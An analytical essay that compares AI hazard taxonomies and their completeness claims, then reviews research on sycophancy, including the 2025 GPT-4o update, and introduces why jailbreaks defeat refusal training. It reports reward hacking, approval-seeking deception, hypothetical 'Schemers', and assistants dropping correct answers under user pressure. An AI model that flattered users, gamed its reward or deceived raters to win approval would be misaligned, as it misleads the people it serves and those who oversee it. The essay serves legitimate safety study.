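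Further experiments in the same paper indicated that this happened mainly to people who knew little about the subject. Those who knew more relied more on the causes they had recalled and less on how hard it had been to recall them. Brainstorming is therefore safer for specialists than for newcomers. A newcomer who struggles to think of a tenth hazard may take the difficulty as evidence that the first nine are nearly all there are, when it reflects the limits of their own knowledge.

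Writing down hazards before reading a published list may be safer for finding missing hazards than for estimating how many remain. If a reader writes down five hazards and two aren't on the list, the list has at least two gaps or some unclear categories. The reader learns much less if all five are there, especially if they learned about hazards from the same sources as the list's author.

### From a car to an unfamiliar technology

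The pruned trees were as neatly laid out as the full one, with clear headings, specific faults under them and a category for everything else. Most readers didn't allow for the missing half of the named branches. A neat layout and a reader's impression that nothing is missing are therefore poor evidence that a hazard list is complete.

The participants in these experiments were familiar with cars. The students had presumably heard of starter motors and vandals, and the mechanics repaired such faults for a living, so they knew about the missing causes, but their estimates didn't reflect them. When a technology is new, there may be causes that nobody knows about. Readers would then be even less likely to notice that something was missing, although the car experiments don't measure how much less likely.

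The participants spent a short time judging a tree that someone else had drawn. Professional analysts draw their own, often over months or years, and other specialists review the result. The experiments therefore don't measure how often professional teams leave out a major branch.

Slovic and colleagues give examples of experts overlooking or misjudging a route to disaster. The designers of the DC-10 airliner hadn't realized that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. Dams and levees made floods rarer, but they also made people feel safe enough to build on flood plains, so the average yearly damage went up. The psychologists chose these cases because something had gone wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how common such failures are, and hindsight makes the omissions look more obvious than they were. The examples do show a kind of gap that the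 car experiment couldn't test. The students only had to remember parts of an existing car, whereas the levee builders would have had to predict how people would respond to the levee.

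## AI hazard taxonomies from 2015 to 2025 and their claims to completeness

Readers seldom notice a missing category, so they rely on a list's authors to tell them how much it covers. AI hazard taxonomies differ greatly in how complete they are claimed to be. Some researchers offered only a few problems that they considered ready for research. Two researchers in Berkeley drew a decision tree in which every harm within its scope must have a place. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) merged other people's lists into a database that it calls comprehensive and that now holds more than 1,700 risks.

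An author can base a claim of coverage on expert judgement, logical construction or merging. Expert judgement means that people who know the field list what they think can go wrong, so the list is as good as their knowledge. Logical construction means defining the categories so that every hazard fits in one, even a hazard that nobody has thought of. Merging combines earlier lists, so it covers much of what others have already published.

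### Lists based on expert judgement

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) sorts the ways an AI system might become dangerous by stage (before or after deployment) and by cause (someone's deliberate act, someone's mistake, something in the system's surroundings, or the system changing itself). This makes a grid of eight cells, and Yampolskiy gave examples for each.

| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
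|---|---|---|
| On purpose | A programmer, a tester or even a janitor sabotages the software | A hacker flips a sign, and a system meant to cure cancer tries to maximize it |
| By mistake | Designers give the system goals that conflict with human values | The system misinterprets a spoken command |
| Environment | Scientists extract the system from an extraterrestrial signal | A cosmic ray flips the bit that keeps the system friendly |
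| Independently | The system improves itself and starts pursuing its own goals | The system behaves well for years while waiting to take over |

Yampolskiy believed this was the first attempt to classify pathways to dangerous AI systematically, but he described the paper as "essentially a classified list" and never claimed it was complete. "Systematic" referred to how he sorted the dangers. A grid like his can prompt an author to consider combinations that a plain list would omit, such as a danger from outside the system that arises before deployment, but the author still has to think of the examples.

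He also warned that most of the problems could go in several cells. He put IBM's Watson, which picked up swearing from bad data, under systems that become dangerous independently after deployment, but the case could just as well be classed as a designer's mistake. Two readers could therefore agree that the grid covers a later failure but disagree about which cell it belongs in.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) has a narrower subject. It covers accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and sorts them by where the design process goes wrong. Its running example is a robot that cleans offices.

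"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) illustrates five kinds of accident with a cleaning robot. Two occur when the designer gives the robot the wrong objective. It may knock over a vase because its objective doesn't mention vases (a negative side effect), or switch off its own vision so that it can't find any messes (reward hacking). A third occurs when the designer knows the right objective but can't check it often. The robot should throw out candy wrappers and keep stray cellphones, but it can't ask the office staff about every object (scalable oversight). The last two can occur even when the objective is right, because the learning goes wrong. The robot might experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (unsafe exploration), or apply office habits on a factory floor (distributional shift).

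Amodei and colleagues said their goal was to highlight "a few concrete safety problems" that were ready for experiments. They named privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy as topics they were leaving to other researchers, which makes these known omissions in the NRC's terms. Their five problems exclude attacks on AI systems because of this decision about scope, so the omission isn't evidence that nobody had thought of such attacks.

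"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also has a structure like the Reactor Safety Study's. Its top-level categories come close to covering every accident: the objective is wrong, the objective is right but impractical to evaluate often, or the objective is right but the system learns badly. The specific mechanisms within those categories depend on what the researchers knew. The paper presents side effects and reward hacking as two broad mechanisms that make it easy to specify a wrong objective, which leaves room for others.

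Five years later, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, revised and expanded that collection. Two of the four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also worked on the 2016 list. The new version has four problems:

- **Robustness:** models should withstand attacks and unusual events.
- **Monitoring:** people should be able to detect misuse and unexpected abilities.
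- **Alignment:** models should pursue human values that are hard to specify.
- **External safety:** researchers should reduce risks from a model's surroundings, such as cyberattacks and poor decisions by the institutions in charge.

In the conclusion of "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", Hendrycks and colleagues called their set of problems "a non-exhaustive list", and they separately said the same of their external safety problems. They chose problems they expected to get harder within the decade, or that more capable systems would make worse.

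The 2021 list by Hendrycks and colleagues included attacks on models under robustness, whereas the 2016 list had left them to other researchers. It also treated unexpected abilities as a new problem arising from recent progress. For example, larger versions of the language model GPT-3 could do arithmetic, although nobody had explicitly trained them to. Even a perfect list of the hazards of 2016's systems would therefore have needed updating by 2021. The 2021 list also included a recommendation that large research groups scan their models for abilities that nobody had yet observed.

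Also in 2021, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind published *Ethical and Social Risks of Harm from Language Models*, which describes 21 risks. A version from the following year has six areas:

- discrimination, hate speech and exclusion
- information hazards, such as leaks of private data
- misinformation
- malicious uses
- harms from human-computer interaction, such as excessive trust in a chatbot
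- environmental and socioeconomic harms

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the 2022 version as a table of 20 risks, half labelled "observed" and half "anticipated". The labels help anyone who checks the list later to tell the forecasts from the reports. The list was about language models, so hazards specific to robots or trading algorithms were outside its scope.

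### Critch and Russell's decision tree

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) is more ambitious and tries to exhaustively classify the risks of societal-scale harm from AI. This means harm to a whole society, or to individuals and groups when it is widespread enough. The classification uses up to five questions about the people who created the technology.

| Question | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|
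| Is one unified group, such as a company or an army, mainly accountable for creating the AI? | Type 1: diffusion of responsibility | Next question |
| Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | Type 2: bigger than expected | Next question |
| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | Type 3: worse than expected | Next question |
| Did they intend it to harm anyone? | Type 4: willful indifference | Next question |
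| Are they mainly state actors? | Type 5: criminal weaponization | Type 6: state weaponization |

The "flash crash" of 2010 belongs to Type 1. Trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, and no single company was responsible.

Critch and Russell illustrated the next three types with short fictional stories. In a Type 2 story, a company generates artificial hate speech to train a filter, and the collection leaks onto the internet. In a Type 3 story, an email assistant gets better feedback when it makes users nervous, so it gradually teaches people to distrust each other, which its makers never wanted. In the Type 4 story, a company's automated testing shows that it can attract users by causing problems that only its tools can solve. Some employees complain, but the business is profitable and nothing changes.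 Types 5 and 6 cover people and governments that use AI to do harm on purpose.

Each of the five questions in Critch and Russell's tree has two possible answers, and every answer leads either to a type or to another question. The tree is therefore exhaustive by construction, regardless of how much they knew about AI.

Even with this guarantee, the questions can be hard to answer. People may disagree about what counts as a "major" impact or a "substantial" risk, and a company's employees may have expected different things. Two careful readers will each find a leaf for the same harm, but they may choose different ones.

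### An exhaustive tree can leave out the mechanism

A chatbot might make millions of people lonelier because its training rewarded it for keeping them talking. The harm is Type 1 if volunteers around the world built the chatbot with nobody in charge, and Type 2 if a small team released it as a toy and did not expect it to become so popular. It is Type 3 if a company expected the chatbot to do a lot of good, and Type 4 if the company saw the warnings and continued for profit. It is Type 5 if criminals built the chatbot to isolate their victims, and Type 6 if a government used it against a rival country. The mechanism is the same in all six cases, so an engineer who knew only the type would not know what to fix.

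The paper's stories have the same feature. In another Type 3 story, governments use an AI mediator that learns to settle disputes in ways that make them increasingly dependent on it. The Type 4 story about the company with the profitable testing system involves essentially the same mechanism, and Critch and Russell point out the similarity. The difference is whether the makers knew about the harm and carried on anyway.

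A single leaf can also contain unrelated mechanisms. Besides the leaked hate speech, Type 2 includes an advice chatbot that becomes unexpectedly popular. It tells stressed users to get some distance from their problems, and groups of friends quit their jobs or drop out of college together. Better data security might have prevented the leak, but to catch the chatbot's effect, its makers would have needed to test it on groups of friends, which they hadn't done.

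Critch and Russell acknowledge that an exhaustive taxonomy can be useless. Their example is a taxonomy that sorts cases by whether the day of the month is a prime number, which covers every harm without helping anyone understand them. They argue that a taxonomy is useful only if it reveals new risks or points to helpful interventions.

The tree sorts risks by accountability because accountability bears on where to look for new risks and which policies might work. It does fairly well by that standard. If no company is responsible for a harm, auditing companies one at a time won't be enough, and some institution needs to watch how their systems interact. If a company knows about a harm and ignores it, outside audits and industry standards make more sense. These conclusions are useful to a regulator, but reaching them doesn't require foreseeing how a particular failure would happen.

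Being able to fit a harm into this tree is therefore very weak evidence that Critch and Russell anticipated it, because any societal-scale harm from AI would have fit. The stories are better evidence because they describe mechanisms and could have turned out to be irrelevant. But Critch and Russell drew the stories from their own knowledge and imagination, and the tree's guarantee of completeness doesn't cover them.

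### The comparison with fault trees

Critch and Russell compare their method to fault tree analysis, which they say engineers often use "to ensure they have covered all possible failures". They argue that if the branches at each node are logically exhaustive, the leaves must cover every circumstance.

The logic of Critch and Russell's tree is correct, and it can guarantee completeness because the tree stops after five questions. Rasmussen's team couldn't guarantee completeness because the lower levels of a reactor's fault tree depend on what engineers know. If someone extended Critch and Russell's tree by trying to list all the ways a product can turn out worse than its makers expected, it would become much more informative but lose its guarantee.

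They also criticize Yampolskiy's grid on logical grounds, calling it non-exhaustive because it presumes that a system's creators share one intention. If several companies build AI systems for different purposes and the harm comes from how those systems interact, there may be no single intention, so asking whether the creators acted on purpose or by mistake makes little sense.

Yampolskiy wrote that a group of AIs might be dangerous even if each one is safe, and he classified this hazard under systems that become dangerous independently. It may not fit the taxonomy's columns properly, but readers of the paper would still have learned about it. That is more useful for preventing accidents than a logically perfect category that contains no hazards.

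Critch and Russell's tree deals with the problem in its first question, which sends every harm without a unified creator to Type 1. They describe this type as a "hedge" in case the other five aren't exhaustive. It works rather like Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row, but it is more useful because Critch and Russell say what might be in it. In one story, automated companies trade with each other until they no longer need people, and then use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

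Some of the labels are narrower than the categories they name. "Criminal weaponization" has to cover every intentional harm by creators who aren't state actors, whether or not they broke a law. One of the paper's examples is a delivery drone program that somebody repurposes to carry explosives. The people who wrote the program didn't intend to harm anyone, so the tree's fourth question would put the case in a different category unless the person who repurposed it also counts as a creator. This ambiguity matters because misuse of well-meant products is a common worry about AI.

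### Merging earlier lists

Slattery and colleagues instead collected existing lists, in a paper whose subtitle includes the word "comprehensive". In April 2024 they searched academic databases for classifications of AI risk, then followed up citations and asked experts what they had missed. They started with more than 17,000 documents and kept 43, from which they extracted 777 risks.

The Causal Taxonomy, one of two schemes used to sort the risks, began as Yampolskiy's grid, which the team chose partly because it seemed simple and comprehensive. The coders found "cause" too broad to apply consistently, so they replaced it. The final version records whether a human or an AI caused the risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. Each of these has a third option, "other", which makes the scheme exhaustive by construction. The coders chose "other"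 for 15% of the risks when recording who was responsible, 27% for intent and 24% for timing.

The Domain Taxonomy sorts risks by subject and began as Weidinger and colleagues' 2022 list. Its developers tried to place other authors' risks in that list and changed the categories when they didn't fit. The risks that most often didn't fit involved AI systems failing or behaving unsafely, weaknesses that attackers could exploit, and competition or poor governance. Weidinger's list covered only language models, but most of these risks apply to language models too, so its narrower scope only partly explains the gaps. The comparison revealed omissions that someone reading only Weidinger's list could easily have missed.

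After three rounds of changes, the taxonomy had seven domains and 23 subdomains, and the team considered it "complete for the set of risks" in its database, a much narrower claim than the subtitle suggests. "Complete" seems to have meant that the categories no longer needed changing, since the team could classify only 91% of the risks in the database by domain and 86% by cause. That left about 70 risks without a domain and 110 without a cause.

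Merging the 43 lists filled many gaps. The average list covered 7 of the 23 subdomains and the broadest covered 16, so a regulator who relied on any single list would have missed at least 7 subdomains that other lists covered.

### Why merged lists inherit shared gaps

Merging works well when each source has different gaps. Suppose each list has a probability q of leaving out a given hazard, and the authors work independently. The chance that all n lists leave it out is then

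qⁿ

The average list covers 7 of 23 subdomains, so it misses about 70% of them. If each of 43 lists independently had a 70% chance of missing a given subdomain, the chance that all of them would miss it is about one in 5 million. On these assumptions, a merged list would be practically complete.

But if nobody has discovered the hazard yet, every list will miss it. Then q is 1, and adding more lists makes no difference because 1⁴³ is still 1. Gaps in lists can have a common cause, just as pump failures can. Authors who write at about the same time, read the same papers and study the same systems will tend to miss the same things.

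The 43 sources were not independent of one another. Weidinger was the first author of three of them. Most were published after 2020, and most didn't review the earlier literature systematically. Of the 23 that specified a type of AI, ten were about large language models. Slattery and colleagues noted that only two of the 43 covered AI agents, and suggested that agents might deserve more attention. Only one source discussed the welfare and rights of AI systems, and without it the merged taxonomy would probably have had no category for that subject.

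The team acknowledged that weaknesses in its sources made the database more likely to have missed risks that those sources had missed.

The rules for including documents probably added a delay. The team wanted broad classifications, so it excluded papers about a single category of risk or a very specific AI tool. This is reasonable for a review of taxonomies, but researchers usually report a newly discovered failure in a paper about that failure, which wouldn't qualify. The review could include the hazard only after someone added it to a broader list.

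A merged list can also miss published work. The database search found only 21 of the 43 sources. Citations led to another 13, including Yampolskiy's grid, and experts suggested nine. Neither the 2016 list by Amodei and colleagues nor the 2021 list by Hendrycks and colleagues is among the 43, perhaps because both are research agendas more than classifications of risk.

The team's check on its search could reveal a missing paper only if the team already knew about that paper. The search used software that learns from reviewers' decisions which documents to show them next, and the team checked whether four key papers turned up. Three did, but a bug put the fourth several thousand places further down the queue. When the reviewers switched to another model, that paper appeared among the first two documents.

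### Growth from 777 risks to more than 1,700

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), the team added 13 frameworks to the database in December 2024, nine in April 2025 and nine more in December 2025, bringing the total to 74 frameworks and more than 1,700 risks. One of the last nine was a 2023 British government paper that already existed when the team did its original search.

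The team records each risk as its source presents it, so the same hazard can appear many times, and the 1,700 entries don't represent 1,700 different hazards. In the first version, for example, 63% of the sources discussed unfair discrimination.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the database's public page, lists 24 subdomains, just one more than in 2024, although the number of risks has more than doubled. This stability is weak evidence that little is missing, because it could have other causes. Some subdomains are broad enough to fit almost any new risk. "Lack of capability or robustness", for example, covers most of the ways a machine can malfunction. People writing newer lists may also have read the older ones and organized their own in a similar way.

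The added subdomain covers risks from interactions between several AI systems. The MIT team's 2024 taxonomy had no separate place for these risks, although Critch and Russell's paper, one of the original 43 sources, had made such interactions central to its first type of risk. The team had found that broad causal categories like "diffusion of responsibility" didn't map onto narrower subjects.

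## Sycophancy

Developers train AI assistants partly on people's opinions of the assistants' answers. Before anyone had measured sycophancy, some researchers suspected that this training would produce it, so the older taxonomies could reasonably have included it.

### How training on approval can reward agreement

Companies usually train AI assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The company has its model write two or more answers to the same question, and crowd-workers mark the one they prefer. Engineers use these choices to train a second model, the preference model, which scores answers by how much people would probably like them. The assistant then writes many more answers, and a training algorithm makes it more likely to produce the kinds that score highly.

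In this simple form of training, accuracy counts only as far as raters notice and care about it. Suppose that 56% of the time, raters prefer an answer that agrees with the user over one that is otherwise equally good. A preference model that learns this pattern will score the agreeable answer a little higher in every such pair. Training repeatedly pushes the assistant toward the higher score, so a slight bias in the ratings can become a strong tendency in the assistant.

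*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. A user asked GPT-4 which country produced the most rice in 2020, and it correctly answered China. The user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" GPT-4 apologized and changed its answer to India, although the user had offered no evidence.

Crowd-workers often write the questions and then choose between the replies, so they may prefer answers that agree with them. The same can happen when users rate replies, for instance with a thumbs-up button. Raters with no stake in the conversation may still like an agreeable manner, or fail to notice that a confident, well-written answer is wrong.

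### Approval and flattery in the taxonomies before December 2022

Ethan Perez and colleagues published the first measurements of sycophancy in December 2022, so only a list published before then can count as a forecast of it. Critch and Russell's story about an email assistant that gets better feedback when it makes users nervous came out in 2023, too late to count.

The 2016 list by Amodei and colleagues describes part of the mechanism behind sycophancy, though the words "sycophancy" and "flattery" don't appear in its main text. They write that designers would ideally train a cleaning robot on how happy a user would be after inspecting its work for a few hours. Such inspections take too long, so designers use quicker signals, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office. A robot that hides a mess under the rug can then score well. Amodei and colleagues also warn that when a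 person's judgement is part of the reward, a system may have an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) suggests that occasional reliable inspections might discourage a cleaning robot from hiding mess under a rug, because a user who looks there will find it. A person who asks a chatbot whether they were right to stop speaking to their sister has no comparable way to check the reply, and may still be pleased with it after thinking about it for hours. With sycophancy, careful judgement can have the same bias as quick judgement, and the paper doesn't address that possibility.

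Hendrycks and colleagues came closer to anticipating sycophancy in 2021. They thought advanced systems might become deceptive "not out of malice" but because deception helps maximize human approval, and they called this a notable weakness of approval as a training target. They wanted research groups to screen for abilities such as writing "convincing but wrong text". However, they worried mainly about capable systems that hide their conduct from monitors, and they proposed remedies such as verifying a model's statements. A sycophantic reply doesn't require planning, and it often contains no false statement for a checker to catch, since a sentence like "Your feelings make sense" is hardly a factual claim.

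The list of risks by Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) covers the outcome of sycophancy better than its cause. They warn that misinformation can make people more confident in unsupported opinions they already hold, and that a model might endorse harmful behaviour and so lead a user to act on it. In their invented example, a user who keeps fighting with their wife asks for advice, and the model cites made-up research in favour of "physical escalation". They labelled this kind of risk as already observed.

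The list attributes false answers to text prediction. A model learns which sentences are likely, but likely sentences aren't always true. This would happen even if nobody rated the model's answers. The researchers who compiled the list between autumn 2020 and summer 2021 said they expected to have missed risks that would become visible only with time.

Yampolskiy's grid has room for sycophancy as well, under designers' mistakes before deployment, but almost any flaw in training would fit there.

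### Christiano and Cotra on systems that seek approval

Two essays outside the taxonomies described the mechanism more directly. *What failure looks like* (2019), by Paul Christiano, who had also worked on the 2016 list, contrasts goals that are easy to measure, such as persuading people, with goals that are hard to measure, such as helping them figure out what is true. A system can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many approaches and keeping the ones that work. Trial and error alone can't teach it to help Bob work out whether electing Alice would bring about the society he wants.

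Christiano expected machine learning to widen the gap between the two kinds of goal. In his scenario, investors who want to improve the world end up surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. He thought this would be one of the most important problems if researchers failed to make AI systems try to do what people want, and said none of his concerns were new.

In September 2021, Ajeya Cotra's *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* used the word "sycophant", which researchers later adopted. It compares training a model to hiring. An eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company must choose an adult to run it, using only interviews and work trials. Some candidates are "Saints" who want to help, some are "Sycophants" who will do anything to please the child in the short term, and some are "Schemers" with their own plans. All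 of them can do well in the trials, so the child can't tell them apart.

Cotra's examples of sycophantic models are dramatic. One puts its clients' money into Ponzi schemes because the returns look excellent, and another secretly releases pathogens so it can quickly develop the cures. Punishing such behaviour after discovering it might not help, because the model might only learn to hide it better.

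Neither essay describes an ordinary chatbot telling people they were right to quarrel with a friend. But an engineer who had read either one could have guessed that an assistant trained on ratings would learn to say what raters like, and designed a test for it.

| Work | Category match | Mechanism match | Priority match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Yes, under reward hacking and scalable oversight | Partial: cheap signals of a user's happiness | Partial: experiments on limited oversight, but none on agreement |
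| *What failure looks like*, 2019 | Not a taxonomy | Yes, in general terms | Yes, for the general problem |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | Yes, under gaming of approval | Close: deceiving people to win approval | Partial: screening for convincing falsehoods |
| Weidinger and colleagues, 2021 | Yes, under misinformation | Only text prediction | Partial: harmful endorsement labelled as observed |
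| Cotra, 2021 | Not a taxonomy | Yes | Yes, as one of two routes to a misaligned model |

### The first measurements, in 2022 and 2023

The early results come from models that developers have long since replaced. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues had language models write the test questions. An invented user gave personal details or stated a view on politics, philosophy or language research, then asked a multiple-choice question. A model counted as sycophantic if it tended to choose the answer the user would favour. According to the summary in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), larger models did this more often, which suggested that the problem could grow as developers built bigger models.

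Real users seldom introduce themselves with a list of opinions, so Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on more realistic tasks.

They asked for feedback on poems, arguments and solutions to mathematics problems, with and without a remark such as "I really like the argument". The assistants praised the same text more when the user claimed to like it and less when the user claimed to dislike it. In another test, the researchers questioned the assistants' answers, as in the rice example. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When users tentatively suggested a wrong answer in advance, accuracy fell by up to 27%, most for Llama 2 and least for GPT-4. The last test used 15 famous poems, each credited to the wrong poet. An assistant that could identify John Donne as the author of "Song" would still discuss it as Sylvia Plath's work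 if the user attributed it to her.

Sharma and colleagues then looked for the cause in 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers fitted a formula to predict people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of that feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight that raters seem to give the feature, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the total into a probability. If the answers are equal on every feature, the total is 0 and the probability is 50%. The most influential features moved the probability by about six percentage points, which corresponds to a weight of roughly 0.24.

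Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose, though not always the best. People also tended to prefer truthful answers. A false answer that agrees with the user therefore gains favour for agreeing, and loses favour for being false only if the rater can tell that it's false.

Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions to test how often raters favour the truth. The preference model used to train Claude 2 rated a persuasive defence of the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually rated a correction with an explanation above the defence, but for the hardest misconceptions it rated the correction below the defence 45% of the time. Crowd-workers with no internet access also favoured the truth less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Collecting more ratings from non-experts may therefore not be enough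 to remove sycophancy.

Optimizing for approval had less consistent effects than the theory predicted. When the researchers used the Claude 2 preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured decreased. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. But it was already sycophantic when that stage began, so human approval can't fully explain its sycophancy.

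*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families, saved at different stages of training, and found two behaviours with different origins. The base models, which had only learned to predict text, all deferred to claims in the prompt. Abandoning a stated answer when the user objected was largely absent from the base models but appeared in every version that had gone through later training.

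The usual explanation therefore fits the rice example better than the case where a user suggests a wrong answer in advance. Even in the rice example, ratings may not be the only cause, because later training also includes imitating sample answers. Text prediction is a more likely cause of deference to claims in the prompt. Weidinger and colleagues used their account to explain false answers in general, but it may be closer to the truth here than the theories about approval.

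### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

By 2025 researchers had named sycophancy, proposed a plausible cause and published tests for it. OpenAI still released a noticeably sycophantic version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The company explained the release in a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), and a longer one on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Both are the company's own accounts and give no test scores, and OpenAI called its view of the cause an early assessment.

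The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback from users, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

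The update did well on most of OpenAI's checks before release. It generally scored well on prepared tests, including tests of behaviour. In an A/B test, which gives different users different versions of a product, the small group that tried the new model seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users.

None of OpenAI's release tests specifically measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. The Model Spec, the company's public guidelines for model behavior, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Researchers at the company were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process.

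Experienced employees also chat with each new model before launch, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed this vague unease against good test results and released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

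The A/B test was a weak safeguard because it had the same flaw as the training. The new reward favoured answers that users liked, and the test then checked whether users liked them. Rasmussen's team would have recognized this as a common-cause failure. The employees' unease was valuable partly because it didn't depend on users' approval.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

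OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some updates early. In its first statement, OpenAI said it would change how it used feedback so that users' long-term satisfaction counted heavily. This change somewhat resembles the thorough inspections that Amodei and colleagues wanted for their robot, and it will work only if people eventually stop being satisfied with flattery.

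Sycophancy was already on OpenAI's list of hazards, so a longer list would not have prevented this release. The company had not given sycophancy enough priority to test for it, much as the NRC had neglected small pipe breaks after its own study ranked them highly.

### How common sycophancy is and how it affects users

Most early tests checked whether a model would agree with a false statement. Researchers have since looked at longer conversations and personal advice. For example, *From Preference Data to Personalization* describes SYCON Bench, a benchmark that measures how quickly and how often a model changes its position under sustained pressure.

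Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how often 11 widely used models endorsed what a user had done. On general requests for advice, the models did so 47% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

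The Reddit comparison is more informative because it uses cases in which people had reached a clear verdict. For general advice, Cheng and colleagues counted only replies that explicitly endorsed or rejected the user's action, which left 885 of 3,027 replies for a typical model. The human answers came from popular Reddit comments and professional columnists, so they probably reflect American norms.

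Two experiments with about 800 participants each then tested the effects on users. In one, people read about a conflict and imagined being the person who had asked for advice. In the other, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight rounds. Some participants got a sycophantic model and others got one that was less inclined to take their side.

On a seven-point scale, people who got sycophantic replies rated themselves as more in the right, by about 2 points in the imagined conflicts and 1 point in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by about 1.5 and 0.5 points. One possible reason is that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

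The smaller effects in real conflicts are probably the better guide to ordinary use. But they are still based on what people, when asked immediately afterwards, said they would do, not what they did. The experiments also compared two kinds of AI advice, so we can't tell whether people would have behaved better with no advice.

Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. This helps explain why OpenAI's A/B test did not reveal the problem. It also means a company can lose users by reducing sycophancy, at least in the short run.

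Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a version in *Science* under the same title, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. It reports an overall gap of 49% between models and people, and finds that a single conversation reduced people's willingness to take responsibility. The prevalence figures still come from 11 models, all now at least a year old, so they may not describe current assistants.

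There is less evidence about the most serious harms. News reports have linked sycophantic chatbots to delusions and physical harm, but Cheng and colleagues limited their experiments to fairly minor conflicts to avoid distressing participants. The results therefore can't show whether agreement from a chatbot causes delusions, or how often.

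## Jailbreaks

Sycophancy can affect people who use a chatbot as its developer intended, whereas a jailbreak requires a user who wants something the developer has trained the model to withhold, such as help with a cyberattack. That user doesn't need to understand the model or break into a computer, because the attack is usually just a message typed into the usual chat box.

### Why wording can defeat safety training

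A language model first learns to predict text, and it picks up dangerous knowledge because that text includes chemistry lessons and discussions of software flaws. The developer then trains the model by rewarding it for following instructions and for refusing harmful requests. Refusal training changes what the model tends to do with its knowledge but usually leaves the knowledge in place.

A language model learns a tendency to refuse from examples, rather than checking each request against a list of forbidden topics. Those examples cover only some of the ways a person could ask. The model learns to understand requests from a far larger body of text, so it can understand many that look nothing like its refusal examples. For some of these, its tendency to follow instructions is stronger than its tendency to refuse, and it complies.

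A hotel might teach a new receptionist to protect guests' privacy by rehearsing calls from strangers who ask directly for a room number. The receptionist may still give out a number when a call sounds different from the rehearsals. Practising more kinds of call helps, but the hotel can't rehearse them all, and a receptionist who refused every request couldn't help guests.

### Adversarial examples

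Researchers had known for almost a decade that someone who searches for inputs that make a trained model fail can find them. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and his colleagues showed that a change too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel an image. Engineers call such an input an adversarial example.

Most later research used a precise version of the problem. If x is an image and f(x) is the label the classifier gives it, the attacker looks for a change δ such that

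f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

The second condition limits the size of the change. In one common version, no pixel may change by more than ε. The image still looks the same to a person, so its correct label stays the same. If the original image's label was right, any different label for the changed image is an error, so a computer can count the errors without human help.

In a jailbreak, the attacker can write anything, at any length, and it doesn't have to resemble a harmless message. People may also disagree about whether the reply is harmful. A classifier that withstands every change to its input smaller than ε has therefore passed a much narrower test than a chatbot faces.

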